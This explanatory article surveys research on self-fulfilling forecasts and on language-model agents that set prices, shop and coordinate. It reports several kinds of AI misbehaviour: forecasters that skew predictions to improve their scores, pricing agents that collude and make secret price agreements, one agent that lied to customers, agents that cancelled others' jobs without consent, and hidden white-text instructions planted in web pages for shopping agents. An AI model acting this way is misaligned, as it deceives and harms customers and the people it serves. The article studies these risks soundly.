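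The machine may not need a detailed model of itself to produce self-fulfilling answers. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* suggests that a belief in extremely good predictors could be enough.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this problem mathematically in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true belief, as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Squared error is an example. If the chance of rain is 70 per cent, a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 90 per cent.

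As with the reacting coin, though, the score also improves when the outcome is more predictable. This is harmless in weather forecasting because nobody can change the weather to make it more predictable.

In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers react, and the actual probability becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

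Three forecasts come true: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The table adds the forecast with the lowest expected squared error.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI that maximised its expected score would announce that a bank run was certain. The announcement would be slightly wrong and would probably destroy the bank. Even if the newspaper allowed only forecasts that come true, an AI scored by squared error would have no reason to prefer a forecast of 10 per cent to one of 90 per cent.

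With plain retraining, the newspaper would instead cover many such banks and use the observed frequency of runs as its next forecast. Its forecast would settle at 10 per cent if it started below 60 per cent, and at 90 per cent if it started above. Retraining could still cause bank runs, but only because of the starting forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when a forecast affects the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the forecaster's true belief gets the best expected score) can reward an inaccurate forecast. Under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the resulting probabilities, except perhaps when it rules out some outcome completely. In 948 random simulations with five possible outcomes, the typical error was about as large as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

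For questions with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, if there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. But the stakes become impractical, because the rule might have to offer millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near a half. No proper scoring rule can do this with three or more outcomes, so the approach doesn't work for most price forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simpler set of rules that discourages manipulation, but it also covers only two outcomes and relies on a model that includes audits.

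### Effects on the people whose behaviour is forecast

A firm could also steer the outcome deliberately by choosing the model with the lowest performative risk. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this would affect the population. Its examples include a drug that works better when patients expect it to, and a traffic forecast that sends drivers to the road predicted to be quieter.

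The table assumes that, if forecasts had no effect, the drug would cure 70 per cent of patients and road A would be the quieter road 70 per cent of the time. It applies the formulas with a moderate response to the forecast (0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, forecast from past results | 70% | 70% |
| Drug, lowest performative risk | 85% | 74.5% |
| Road A, forecast from past results | 70% | 58% |
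| Road A, lowest performative risk | 58.8% | 61.4% |

A forecast that minimises performative risk exaggerates the drug's benefits but also cures more patients. In the traffic case, such a forecast changes traffic less than the ordinary forecast does, because drivers' reactions make the quieter road harder to predict and the firm gains by limiting those reactions. If drivers respond strongly but more slowly than the firm updates its forecasts, traffic can instead swing back and forth between the roads.

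Strong positive feedback can turn small differences into large ones. At a feedback gain of 0.5, a drug that would cure 51 per cent of patients gets a forecast of 100 per cent and cures 75.5 per cent. One that would cure 49 per cent gets a forecast of zero and cures 24.5 per cent. Tsoy and colleagues assume that outcomes respond linearly to forecasts, which fits weak influence better than cases like this.

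In lending, the benefit from steering would be small. Suppose a borrower has a 10 per cent chance of default and the feedback gain is 0.12. The model with the lowest performative risk would forecast 3.7 per cent, and the resulting low interest rate would reduce the actual chance to 9.2 per cent. The expected squared error would fall only from 0.090 to 0.087. But a lender that set its interest rate to break even on the 3.7 per cent forecast would lose an average of about $60 on each $1,000 loan, so it would have good reason to drop the model.

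### Scoring forecasters differently

One fix is to ask for a separate forecast for each decision the firm might take. An iBuyer could ask what a neighbourhood's prices will be if it buys 100 houses and if it buys none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such questions have correct answers if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. That condition would not hold if house sellers also read the forecast.

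The forecaster could still gain by influencing the decision. Suppose a shop can run one of two advertising campaigns, a bold one with a 50 per cent chance of success or a safe one with a 25 per cent chance. If the forecaster reports both figures correctly, the shop picks the bold campaign and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster gives the bold campaign a 20 per cent chance, the shop picks the safe one and the expected error falls to 0.19. Nobody finds out that the 20 per cent figure was wrong, because the shop never runs the bold campaign.

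Boeken and colleagues offer two ways to remove this incentive. The shop could reward the forecaster mainly for the campaign's success, with an accuracy bonus too small to justify choosing a worse campaign. To set that bonus, the shop would need to know the smallest possible difference in value between the campaigns, and the forecaster would no longer be neutral about the result. Alternatively, the shop could run the chosen campaign several times, estimate how much of the error was due to chance, and subtract that part. The forecaster would then gain nothing by picking the more predictable campaign, but this method does not work for one-off decisions.

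Hudson's solution is to make forecasters compete. Each is scored on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so a more predictable outcome helps them all equally. If one forecaster gives the bold campaign a 20 per cent chance and another correctly says 50, the shop acts on the more favourable forecast and picks the bold campaign. The misleading forecaster then has an expected squared error of 0.34, against 0.25 for the other, so it gets the lower score.

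Hudson tested competitive scoring in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. An ordinary model trained to account for its effect on the decision became very accurate about the actions the user chose but less accurate across all actions, and the user's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competition also removed steering that a model had already learned. The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information, which rival firms rarely do, and they establish only a weak incentive to be right about options the user rejects.

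The remaining approach is to score a forecast only when nobody sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. At random, a machine occasionally hides the oracle's answer and later scores it against the outcome. When people read the answer, the oracle gets no reward, so it gains nothing by influencing them.

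The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small program to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without readers got a forecast of 6 and earned 7.8. The only accurate forecast for that company, once people had read it, would have been 10.5.

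A prediction's effect on the outcome can be an advantage when the prediction is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them.

Hold-out groups are a more practical version of the same idea. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital that collects data by withholding its model's recommended treatment from some patients, which raises an obvious ethical problem. A house-buying firm could do something similar with fewer ethical problems by valuing some houses without publishing the figures or making offers, and scoring its model only on their sale prices. But if the firm's purchases nearby had raised those prices, its own influence would still affect the score.

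## AI agents that price, buy and sell at scale

Someone has to build or train a valuation model or a Q-learning program for one specific job, whereas an AI agent built on a language model can start work from a paragraph of plain English. The same agent can set prices for many products, plan several steps ahead, negotiate, and take account of how rivals will react to a price. Thousands of firms might also use the same underlying model, so its mistakes could appear in many places at once. Any of these features could strengthen the feedback between software and prices, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

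Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024).

### Language models as price setters

Fish and colleagues put two agents into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Each agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and set one firm's price for 300 rounds. It received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, but it had no information about the demand curve and could not send messages.

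If each unit costs $1 to supply, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One version included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales. Agents given this version charged an average of $1.69 in the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The other version instead repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability. Agents given that version charged more, sometimes more than the monopoly price, and earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When the researchers asked both kinds of agents whether undercutting increases sales, they always answered yes, so the statement about undercutting had not given the first group new information.

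In theory, sellers who care less about the future should compete harder, because losses from a later price war matter less to them. A third version of the instructions therefore told the agents to prefer early profits to late ones. The average price hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars in their notes more often than before.

The effect has persisted with better models. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was $1.79, and profits were 43 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

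The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues rewound the GPT-4 runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose its price again. The price rose by about 4 cents on average, and it fell by about the same amount when the sentence recommended undercutting instead. This is good evidence that written reasoning about rivals affects the prices an agent sets.

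The threat of a price war may have been weak. In the runs with the highest prices, an agent whose rival had been 10 cents cheaper in one round charged only about 1 cent less in the next. If the rival stayed 10 cents cheaper, the response would grow to about 2 cents. At that rate, a seller that permanently cut its price from $1.92 to $1.72 would face a rival charging $1.88 and earn about 16 per cent more. These figures come from ordinary play, though, and a sudden large cut might provoke a stronger reaction.

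There is less evidence about whether agents plan to move markets. When GPT-4 set prices for a monopoly, it found the best price in all 12 runs if it could keep its notes, but in only 6 of 12 if the researchers erased them after every round. Written memory therefore helps an agent learn about a market, but that is very different from planning to move one. The simulated traders that learned to create bubbles are better evidence of the danger, but they were not language models.

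### Sellers that use different models

Competing firms will often buy their software from different companies, which might make it harder for their agents to settle on a high price. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers and four cheap models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. In this market, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. The table shows eight of the combinations.

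| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Profit (0% = competitive, 100% = monopoly) | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | $1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| All Gemini | $2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT | $2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
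| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

*Results are averages over the last 50 rounds.*

When prices settled, they usually did so within about 30 rounds, while Q-learning programs typically needed about 850,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices once a day could therefore reach a high price in about a month.

The GPT sellers made less than they would have under competition because they charged too much. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices, so the market price followed whichever seller had changed its price last. Nothing in such a rule brings the price back to a profitable level, just as nothing corrects a forecast when the feedback gain is 1.

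Using different models did not reliably lower prices. Profits averaged 31 per cent on Lee's scale across the mixed markets and 40 per cent in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The market with one seller of each kind was close to competitive, but the one shared by Gemini and Claude had the highest profits of all. Lee argues that markets with Gemini tend to settle at high prices because Gemini always starts high and soon stops lowering its price. The evidence for any single mixture is weak. After a correction for testing seven mixtures, only the fall in profits with one seller of each kind remained statistically significant, and on only one of two tests.

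The sellers that kept prices high earned less than the rivals that undercut them. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged an average of $1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers $1.79. Because of that six-cent difference, DeepSeek reached 87 per cent on the profit scale and Gemini only 59 per cent. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, the Gemini seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time. Similarly, when Fish and colleagues gave their two sellers different instructions, the one that charged less earned more.

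The high prices in Lee's markets thus seem to depend more on agents that have stopped reacting than on agents punishing price cuts, so any seller willing to experiment could undercut them. If one of the four sellers cuts its price to $1.50 while the others charge the monopoly price, its profit rises by 70 per cent. A human shopkeeper or a simple repricing program might discover this quickly.

Lee used one set of instructions and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so stronger models may behave differently. But another experiment also found that mixing models offers little protection against collusion. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of firms that choose how much to produce, and found that pairs using models from different AI companies colluded about as much as pairs that shared a model. Telling the agents not to collude did not help, but an external enforcement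 system did.

### Agents that can send messages

Agents that can talk to each other may explicitly agree on prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game for three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

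When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone do not prove it, because the agents all paid the same wholesale price of 10 and fierce competition would also have pushed them to the same price, just above 10. Anthropic does not report the price they settled on.

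Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses, also let them exchange messages. Fish and colleagues report that the models used these messages to collude. A blog post about the test, *From Bankruptcy to Cartel Leader*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made secret price agreements with rival agents, lied to customers and reached a record $8,017. That total does not show how much the agreements added.

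An agent that works in several markets can also avoid competition by leaving some of them to its rival. In an experiment that *Institutional AI* set out to replicate, two agents each sold two products and could not communicate. Over time, each withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Some specialisation of this kind would happen under ordinary competition, because the cheaper producer can profitably sell more. The experiment also did not test an agent operating in hundreds of markets.

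### Shared models and shared mistakes

Copies of one model often make the same choice where people would differ. In Lee's 220 trials of each model, Gemini always opened at exactly $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets ended far above the monopoly price. Some stayed at the opening $3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. All four sellers in each market had made the same mistake, so none had a cheaper rival to follow.

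Anthropic found the same uniformity outside pricing. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 gave their part of the project the same name. In another test, agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they sent it automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

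Valuation errors distort a market more when investors share them than when each investor errs independently. Suppose 100 investors value the same houses, and each valuation is typically 5 per cent too high or too low. The average valuation is typically 0.5 per cent out if the errors are independent, but 5 per cent out if all the investors use one model with the same data. Dividing the investors equally between three unrelated models reduces the error only to 2.9 per cent.

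Three companies dominate the supply of AI agents. Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), from France's competition authority, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more than 84 per cent of the global market in May 2026. This figure covers agents of all kinds, and pricing software may be less concentrated. Even if it applied to pricing, four competing sellers would rarely all pick the same supplier. If sellers chose at random and the three companies had equal shares, this would happen about 2 per cent of the time, or 13 per cent if one company had 60 per cent of the market.

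Agents in real firms also have different instructions and data, so Anthropic expects them to vary more than the agents in its experiments. But it still expects them to behave much more alike than people when many of them face the same situation, such as a sudden fall in house prices.

### Agents that shop

Agents have already traded with real money on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bargained over people's belongings, including a spray-painted picture of a jack-o'-lantern listed at $10, and the owners then met to swap the goods. Roya News' *AI systems acting as agents successfully complete real financial transactions among themselves* (2026) reports that 69 people took part and the deals totaled thousands of dollars.

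Many more people use agents to choose what to buy than to pay for it. Agents send online shops less than 5 per cent of their traffic, a share that could rise to between 20 and 25 per cent by 2030, according to a press release on *AI agents*, an opinion by France's Autorité de la concurrence. These figures are for visits, not sales. Services that let an agent complete a purchase were not yet available in France when the authority published its opinion.

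Shopping agents could push sellers to cut prices, because an agent could question hundreds of shops, even about products not listed on their websites, while a person may give up after comparing three. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to test this. Customers' agents searched for businesses such as Mexican restaurants, asked the businesses' agents about menus and prices, and placed orders. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search system worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew.

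All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. If a customer's agent takes the first acceptable offer, a restaurant gains more from replying sooner than from cutting its prices, so such agents would do little to bring down sellers' high prices.

Sellers may learn to exploit shopping agents' biases. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which an online platform and its sellers separately learned strategies for doing this, which together harmed consumers without any agreement. The Belgian legal website Lexgo warns of a cruder method, which is to hide instructions to the agent in a web page, for example in white text on a white background.

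Buyers' agents can also hold prices below the competitive level. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, with the higher bidder paying its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to almost the full value. When the researchers told the agents that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value per auction, which left the seller with about 77 per cent. When the researchers instead told them that higher bids win more often, the seller received almost the full value.

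Agents may also provide better information, but they do not always share what they have. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. Groups using Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents in each group had to persuade each other, whereas in a market an agent with information showing that a house is a bargain can simply bid for it.

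### Agents that serve different people

Conflicts can also arise when each person's agent serves that person reasonably well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups of such agents with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget of computing time that was too small for all their jobs.

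| Who decided how to use the budget | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all the researchers | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

*Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible.*

Larger groups did worse, partly because fewer agents did anything. With four Sonnet 5 agents, 66 per cent acted at some point, compared with 10 per cent with sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Agents usually completed more valuable work in runs with this interference, so judging runs by total output would have favoured it.

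Some fixes were simple. In a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time at booking urgent patients without leaving the patients they displaced unbooked. Clearer booking instructions raised this to 95.3 per cent, above the 84.3 per cent that a single agent had achieved without those instructions. In group food orders, agents sometimes paid before reading a message about what someone wanted. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with about 46 per cent when they reran the orders unchanged.

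Unlike most markets, these settings had no price to show the researchers' agents whose job was most urgent. A price could have helped them coordinate. The comparison would also look different if the agents were rival shops, because a single agent that set all their prices would be a cartel, and customers would benefit if the shops coordinated poorly.

### Liability and the regulators' response

If two shopkeepers each tell an agent to maximise profit and the agents settle on a high price, it is unclear whether anyone has broken the law. Lexgo points out that lawful parallel pricing is hard to distinguish from illegal signalling between competitors. The shopkeepers may not realise that anything is wrong. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, the answer was no. They also quote a US Justice Department official who warned companies that "'The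 model did it' is not compliance".

The pattern Lee found would also make it harder for an investigator to decide which seller to pursue. The seller that led prices up profited least among Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and the one that profited most had only charged a few cents less. Explicit messages like those in Anthropic's game would make a case easier to prove because they leave a written record of an agreement, but a court would still have to decide whether an owner who never read them is responsible.

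Collusion is only a small part of the French authority's opinion. Those it consulted, including firms, thought collusion could become a real risk if agents began to take part in price negotiations. The authority is more concerned that online shops will come to depend on a few agents that decide which products customers see, and that large technology companies will use agents to favour their own services. It tested how agents choose their sources, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the authority asked them 550 shopping questions. The authority recommends applying existing law fully and trying non-binding guidance before new rules. It also wants users to be able to move their data between agents, and open technical standards that no dominant company controls.

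Research reports on multi-agent risk cover more than markets. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which summarises the 2025 study *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, calls for new ways to detect these risks and for safety research on groups of systems as well as single ones. The foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, from August 2026, argues that individually safe agents may be unsafe as a group, and that copies of a model may misbehave in the same way at the same time. Its examples are cyberattacks and an attempt to slip malicious code into a software project, so they are indirect evidence about prices. The foundation also warns that it will be hard to help agents cooperate without helping them collude.

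### From small simulated markets to whole economies

The closest evidence from real firms is a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which Fish and colleagues cite. It found that companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. But the study covers AI pricing in general, not just language-model agents, and firms with growing markups may be more likely to buy new software. No study like the one of German petrol stations seems to have measured how language-model agents affect real prices yet.

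High prices should be harder to sustain in most real markets than in the simulated ones. The pricing experiments had two to eight sellers, no new entrants, and no buyers who could bargain or organise. A real shop also faces rivals with different costs and products, including some that still set prices by hand. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Lee, a seller that charged slightly less than its rivals usually earned more, so a single independent seller could undo much of the agents' price increase.

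However, the experiments studied one market at a time, while a popular model could set prices in thousands. Suppose agents based on one model set a quarter of the prices in every market, and an update leads them to overestimate what customers will pay by 4 per cent. If they raise their prices by that amount, the average price in every market rises by 1 per cent. The feedback gain is at most 0.25 if the other sellers do not react, so retraining on the new prices would soon remove the error. But the error would affect every market at once, so it could not cancel out as the separate mistakes of thousands of shopkeepers mostly do.

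The gain would be higher if other sellers raised their prices in response. If they passed on half of any rise in the average price, the gain would be 0.4 and the original 1 per cent would grow to 1.6 per cent. If they matched the average completely, as Lee's GPT sellers roughly did, only lost sales could bring prices down again, and 200 rounds of lost sales were not enough to do so in Lee's all-GPT markets.
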